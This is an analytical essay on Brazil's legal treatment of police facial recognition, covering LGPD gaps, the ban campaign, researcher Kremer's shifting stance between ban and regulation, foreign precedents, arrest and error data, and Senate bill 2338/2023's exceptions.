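The LGPD treats biometric data as sensitive, so a bank has to follow stricter rules when it stores a customer's face template than when it stores an address. But Article 4(III) exempts data processing done solely for public security, national defence, state security, or the investigation and prosecution of crimes, which covers most police work.

The first paragraph of the same article can be read in two ways. Costa and Kremer read it as keeping the general principles of data protection in force everywhere, including necessity, transparency and non-discrimination, along with people's rights to see and correct their data. On that reading, police with perfectly accurate software could still break the law by using it in a discriminatory way. But the paragraph provides that a specific law will govern this processing and must respect those principles and rights.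 Bottino and colleagues summarise it more narrowly, as a requirement for that later law. They don't say who wrote their legal chapter, so it doesn't show which reading Kremer now prefers. The narrower reading seems closer to the text, and it would give people little to rely on until Congress acts.

The Constitution may offer stronger protection. Bottino and colleagues note that the Supreme Court recognised data protection as a separate fundamental right in 2020 and that a constitutional amendment made it explicit in February 2022. They expect the right to matter in public security despite the gap in the LGPD. But in September 2022 the court allowed federal agencies to share citizens' data through a common register, on conditions that Bottino and colleagues consider far too open. People also have difficulty using their rights to see and correct data collected by street cameras because, as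 Rodrigues reports, the authorities mostly scan them without their knowledge.

A separate law, the LGPD Penal, was supposed to fill the gap. In 2019 the Chamber of Deputies set up a commission of jurists to draft it. The *Anteprojeto de Lei de Proteção de Dados para segurança pública* (2020), their draft of 68 articles, is modelled on the LGPD and the European Union's 2016 directive on police data. It would bind federal, state and municipal authorities. Article 43 would forbid continuous, real-time identification of unspecified people for public security, unless it was connected to an individual criminal case and authorised by both a law and a court decision. That would rule out routine scanning of crowds however accurate the software was, so the draft is closer to Kremer's structural argument than an accuracy standard would be.

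ENCCLA (2021), the national strategy against corruption and money laundering, objected to the draft and proposed changes to reconcile privacy with public security and prosecution. ITS Rio (2021) warned that the draft would still leave national defence and state security without rules. Its example was the federal revenue service's facial recognition in airports, which could serve several purposes at once, making it unclear which legal regime applied.

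By 2023 no member of Congress had introduced the jurists' draft as a bill, according to Bottino and colleagues. A rival LGPD Penal, bill 1.515 of 2022 by the then deputy Coronel Armando, was already before Congress. Digital-rights groups wanted Congress to shelve it because it dropped many safeguards and gave the state too much discretion. Kremer may have meant this bill when she said in December 2022 that an LGPD Penal bill was in progress. The gap remained in December 2025, when Lobato and Trinks published *Proteção de dados e vigilância na segurança pública brasileira*.

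The national data protection agency, the ANPD, has limited powers in this area. Under article 4, it can issue technical opinions on the excluded activities and must request impact reports from the bodies responsible. It published a study of biometrics and facial recognition in 2024 and invited public comments on biometric data in 2025, but neither created binding rules for police cameras. CESeC and the DPU list the lack of ANPD supervision as a feature of police facial recognition in Brazil.

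## Ban, moratorium or regulation: what she has supported and what opponents answer

Critics of police facial recognition want different laws. These would have different effects on a street camera that searches for people with arrest warrants. A total ban would switch it off for good, and a moratorium would switch it off until a set date or until the police met stated conditions. A ban with exceptions would allow facial recognition only for listed purposes, so the camera could keep running only if the list included arrest warrants. Permitted use with safeguards would leave it running, under rules on who checks the alerts, how high the match threshold is and who audits the results.

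Kremer called for a ban in an October 2022 article. Two months later she told interviewers that she was criticising the misuse of facial recognition, not the technology itself. Whether she contradicted herself depends largely on what kind of ban she meant.

### What the campaign asks for

Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira wants a total ban on facial recognition, but only in public security. It set out its reasons in Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais de reconhecimento* (2022), an open letter dated 8 March. By June, when the coalition emailed a copy to a Senate commission, 46 organisations had signed, including the international digital-rights group Access Now and associations of street vendors and sex workers in Pernambuco.

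The signatories mainly argue that constant, indiscriminate surveillance violates people's rights even if the software never makes a mistake. They say it treats everyone in the street as a suspect and may frighten people away from protests. They therefore ask for a ban "and not only" a moratorium, which would imply that the problem could be fixed. They also argue that software that recognised Black, Indigenous or trans people more reliably would make it easier for a hostile government to track them.

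This is a judgement about what the state may do to people it has no reason to suspect, so no accuracy test can refute it. It applies most clearly to cameras that scan crowds, and is weaker against a detective who compares one image from a robbery with a police database. The letter leaves some doubt about whether the ban would cover that kind of search. In a footnote, the signatories define public security as the work of the police, including the Civil Police, who investigate crimes, but they also note that the draft LGPD Penal treats public security and criminal prosecution as separate activities. The doubt matters because José Domingos Leitão's wrongful arrest probably began with such a search.

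The campaign makes five demands. It wants federal, state and municipal rules that prohibit the technology, including when governments hire private firms to run it. It wants existing projects to end immediately, with plans for redress. It wants governments to publish impact reports with the number of stops and arrests and the rates of false positives and negatives. The police could meet this demand without accepting the others. The campaign also asks companies not to supply the systems and banks not to finance them. Finally, it calls on public defenders, prosecutors and the data protection agency to work for the ban, in court if necessary.

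### Kremer's record up to the 2022 article

According to her Lattes CV, Kremer made an oral statement on facial recognition to the Chamber of Deputies' special commission on combating racism in 2020. The next year she spoke in Rio's city council about Rio Luz, a street-lighting project that was to include facial recognition cameras. Pablo Nunes of CESeC and the computer scientist Nina da Hora took part in the same presentation. The CV does not record what she asked the politicians to do on either occasion.

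Also in 2021, she spoke for Coalizão Direitos na Rede at a public hearing on bill 21/2020, an early attempt to regulate AI. The hearing was about AI regulation in general and took place before the coalition published the open letter.

By then Coding Rights, where Kremer was a fellow, was helping to build the campaign, according to its annual report for 2021. With CESeC, the consumer group Idec and MediaLab at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, it had also helped draft two bills to ban facial recognition in public security, one for the city of Rio and one for the state. Kremer worked on policy and advocacy there, so she may well have worked on the bills, but Coding Rights did not name the drafters.

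Kremer presented a podcast for Coding Rights with another fellow, Vanessa Koetz, called "Facial Recognition: Automating Oppression?" They interviewed Nunes and the trans activist Mariah Rafaela Silva about the risks of introducing the technology without an informed public debate.

The June 2022 copy of the open letter lists da Hora among its individual signatories but not Kremer. This is only weak evidence that Kremer had reservations, because Coding Rights signed as an organisation and neither Koetz nor the organisation's founder, Joana Varon, signed individually. The staff seem to have relied on the organisation's signature instead of adding their own.

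The article is much better evidence. Costa and Kremer submitted it on 21 March 2022, 13 days after the date of the open letter. In the conclusion, they write that it "has never been so important" to put a ban on this technology into effect. Their reasons are the secrecy around contracts, software and databases, the lack of a specific law, and the many reports of violence in policing.

Publishing the contracts and passing a law would remove most of those reasons, so on their own those reasons justify a moratorium as much as a ban. Elsewhere in the article, Costa and Kremer argue that the technology makes racially selective policing look neutral. New legislation wouldn't necessarily change that, so the case for a permanent ban has to rest on this argument.

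In their closing paragraph, they make the proposal broader and vaguer by recommending a ban on "any AI system" that involves discriminatory processes and widens the structural problems that keep vulnerable groups from their rights. This could extend far beyond police facial recognition, to credit scoring for example, but someone would first have to show that a given system discriminates. They also ask the jurists who were then drafting an AI law to study surveillance technologies and base legal solutions on public debate. This request is slightly at odds with having already decided on a ban, though a ban would also need a law.

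### The December 2022 interview

When Ricci and Torres asked Kremer how this kind of technology harms people, she said the target of the criticism was "not the use of the technology itself" but its misuse. She meant cases where people build facial recognition for one purpose but others experience it as violence, especially racial violence.

The remark fits a ban limited to policing. Just before it, she had distinguished police use of facial recognition from private companies' use of it to authenticate customers in apps. Just after it, she gave public security as an example of misuse. She could therefore want to prohibit police use and still accept a face check in a banking app. But her objections also extended to authentication, because she went on to say that these technologies are unsafe for the population and harm trans people there as well.

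A preference for regulation would also explain much of what she said. She complained that governments were adopting the systems without rules or risk assessments, and said that security and national defence would need specific regulation. Ricci and Torres then asked her directly about São Paulo's bill 385/2022, which would prohibit public authorities in the state from using facial recognition, and she didn't endorse a ban. She may have hesitated because the bill covered all public authorities and not only the police, but she didn't give that reason.

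She said it was hard to see such bills producing "robust" results for society as a whole. She was more likely doubting the bills' chances than objecting to their aim, because she had just described a political and legal climate that favours policing over fundamental rights.

She could also have changed her mind in the nearly nine months between the article's submission and the interview, but she doesn't withdraw her earlier call in the interview. The reading that requires the least guesswork is that she wanted a ban on police use and regulation of other uses. It is less clear whether she wanted the police ban to continue once Brazil had a proper law. The campaign rules out such a law as a solution, but she doesn't do so in either text.

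Her work in 2023 dealt with both a ban and regulation. Her chapter on the LGPD Penal concerned the lack of rules for security professionals who handle sensitive data. Thallita Lima, one of her co-authors on the CESeC text, had signed the open letter. Kremer also sat on the examining board for a University of Brasília master's dissertation called "Banir ou regular" ("Ban or regulate"), on facial recognition and police racism in the birthplace of big tech. Her 2024 talk at Illinois was about regulation. This work does not show that she changed her position, because a scholar can study how to regulate a practice she would rather see banned.

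### What became of the foreign bans

Costa and Kremer saw an international trend towards bans, especially in the United States. They named San Francisco, Portland, Minneapolis, Cambridge, Oakland and New Orleans, and mentioned dozens of other municipalities.

San Francisco prohibited its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in 2019. The ban was still law in 2024, when the Washington Post reported that the city's officers had asked outside agencies to run searches for them. New Orleans is a worse precedent because its council banned the technology in 2020 but in July 2022, three months before the article appeared, let police use it again to investigate violent crimes. In 2025 the Post reported that a private camera network had also been sending the city's officers live alerts.

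Costa and Kremer also cite Italy, whose moratorium never fully applied to the police. A December 2021 law suspended video surveillance with facial recognition in public places, and parliament later extended the suspension to the end of 2025. But the law exempted police work against crime, generally if the data protection authority approved the system, so for the police it was closer to a licensing rule.

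In June 2021 the EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in publicly accessible spaces. Costa and Kremer present this as a recommendation of the AI Act, but it was an opinion on the Commission's draft, and legislators only partly followed it. The Act they passed in 2024 forbids police to use automated recognition to identify people in public in real time, except to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The prohibition took effect in February 2025.

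*Miniguia para juristas sobre o uso de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (Moreira, 2022), the campaign's guide for lawyers, also lists a British judgment against police facial recognition under the heading of worldwide repercussions. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because its rules left officers too much discretion and because it had not properly examined the software for bias. The force rewrote its policies and resumed using the technology. Most of these examples support strict regulation at least as well as a total ban. That does not make the Brazilian campaign wrong, but a deputy in Brasília could cite the same places to argue for a weaker law.

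### The case for keeping the cameras

Brazilian authorities defend facial recognition mainly by pointing to the people they catch with it. Correio Braziliense (2025) described it as essential for police in the Federal District to identify fugitives, find missing people and carry out stops. With a photograph and one click, an officer can see every incident a person has been involved in. This goes well beyond searching for people with warrants, since these records presumably include complaints that never led to a charge.

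Bahia's security department had announced more than 1,000 captures by the end of 2023. In 2025 São Paulo's city government put up a public display, known as the *prisômetro* ("prison-meter"), to count arrests made with Smart Sampa, and the number of captured fugitives passed 1,000 that year. Rio's police can cite the high capture rate in *Reconhecimento Facial*. That study came from a training course for police officers, so it isn't an outside audit, but its finding is plausible.

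These arrests matter because some of the people on the lists are wanted for murder or rape, and their victims have a strong interest in seeing them caught. Critics don't dispute that the cameras find people. According to Rápido no Ar, CESeC said the true number of arrests was much higher than the 509 it had found.

The arrest totals still leave out most of the information needed for a public decision. They don't show how many innocent people were stopped, the race of those arrested, what share of them police would have found anyway, or whether crime fell. They also count the arrest of a murder suspect and the arrest of a parent who owes child support, a debt for which Brazilian courts can order detention, as equal successes. Nunes told the Chamber of Deputies in 2025 that the technology burdens the police with false suspicions and does nothing to prevent crime.

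In Feira de Santana in 2019, for example, the police could truthfully have announced 33 captures without mentioning the other 870 alerts. Moreira, arguing for the campaign, presents the same figures as the result for all of Bahia, which makes the state's system look less productive than it was.

Moreira also cites a 2019 operation at Rio's Maracanã stadium in which police detained 11 people because of the software, 7 of them by mistake. That result is damning for the operation, but the sample is small and old. Her foreign figures, a 96% error rate from Detroit's police chief and 81% from a University of Essex study in London, date from 2019 and 2020. These percentages, like any share of mistaken alerts, depend on who is in the crowd as well as on the software.

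Cost is a stronger objection. If the 600 million reais that Transparência Brasil reports for Bahia had produced 3,000 arrests, each would have cost 200,000 reais. Moreira adds that spending on schools, health and housing also contributes to public safety. A police chief might reply that such policies take years to work, and that police need to catch fugitives who are riding the metro now.

### Human review, audits and thresholds

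Supporters of allowing the technology would address its errors by requiring a human check of every alert, outside audits and a strict match threshold. The audits would supply the figures that the campaign demands.

Judging by Brazilian cases, human review is the weakest of these safeguards. According to Moreira, the Federal District Civil Police's Identification Institute, a specialist unit, misidentified Leitão, who spent three days in custody. In another case from the district, in 2019, an expert report matched 23-year-old Eduardo Wendel Pereira dos Santos to footage of a bus robbery that happened while he was at a notary's office with his mother.

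Two of Moreira's other cases involved live cameras. In Rio in 2019, police took a woman to the station because the software estimated a more than 70% chance that she was a fugitive. The real fugitive was already in prison, and checking prison records would have prevented the stop. In Salvador in 2021, cameras followed an office worker named Davi through 15 metro stations before officers stopped him, compared his identity document with the wanted man's picture and saw the mistake. Control room staff could have compared the pictures more carefully during his journey.

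These cases show poor review, and better review is possible. A force could, for instance, require two people to approve an alert independently, and check the warrant before sending a patrol. The campaign replies that no safeguard answers its main objection, because the cameras would still scan everyone. Moreira is less consistent on this point than the open letter. She concludes that facial recognition is not worth it "in its current state of development", so opponents can answer that Brazil should wait for the technology to improve, an argument the letter's signatories had already rejected.

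### The Brazilian bills

The campaign has had little success in law. Neither Rio bill had stopped the state's police from using facial recognition by 2024, when an Agência Pública investigation published by Brasil de Fato found both forces using it without specific legislation. São Paulo's bill 385/2022 hasn't stopped public authorities from using it either. Smart Sampa was still under discussion when Kremer gave her interview, and the city has since put it into operation.

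The federal government has moved towards allowing police to use facial recognition. In 2025 the Ministry of Justice issued ordinance 961, which permits this under certain rules. Lannes and Furuya, in *Portaria MJSP nº961/2025 e o reconhecimento facial no Brasil*, set out to check whether state and municipal projects comply, using reports from O Panóptico. An ordinance is easier to change than a law, since a new minister can replace it without a vote in Congress.

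The most important text is bill 2338/2023, a general law on AI. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024 after considering almost 200 amendments (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024). It sorts AI systems by risk and sets different rules for each level. In Brasil de Fato's coverage before the vote, André Fernandes, director of a technology-law institute in Recife that belongs to the coalition, welcomed some of the bill's advances but criticised its gaps on police facial recognition.

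On paper, the Senate's text bans remote biometric identification in real time in public places. It then makes four exceptions:

- criminal investigations and trials, with a judge's prior approval, if there is reasonable evidence against the person, no other means of proof is available and the offence is not a minor one;
- searches for victims of crime and missing people, and serious, imminent threats to life or physical safety;
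- people caught in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, provided that police tell a judge immediately;
- the recapture of escaped defendants and the enforcement of arrest warrants and other restrictive court orders.

The exception for warrants covers the main use of Brazilian police cameras. Bahia could keep scanning Carnival crowds for everyone on its warrant list, including people wanted for minor or non-violent offences. The European law's exception is much narrower, allowing searches for suspects only in listed serious crimes. The draft LGPD Penal would also have been stricter. The Senate's ban also applies only to real-time identification, so it would not cover a later database search like the one that probably led police to Leitão.

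If the bill became law in this form, it would do little about the harm Kremer describes, because the police would still use the same warrants to decide whom to look for. It would mainly stop uses beyond those warrants, such as tracking demonstrators who are not suspected of anything.

A special committee of the Chamber of Deputies held 12 public hearings on the bill between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) set 25 November as the deadline for the committee's report and left the rest of November and December for debate and a committee vote. The full Chamber did not vote on the bill in 2025. Any changes the deputies make to the Senate's text, including to the exception for warrants, must go back to the Senate.
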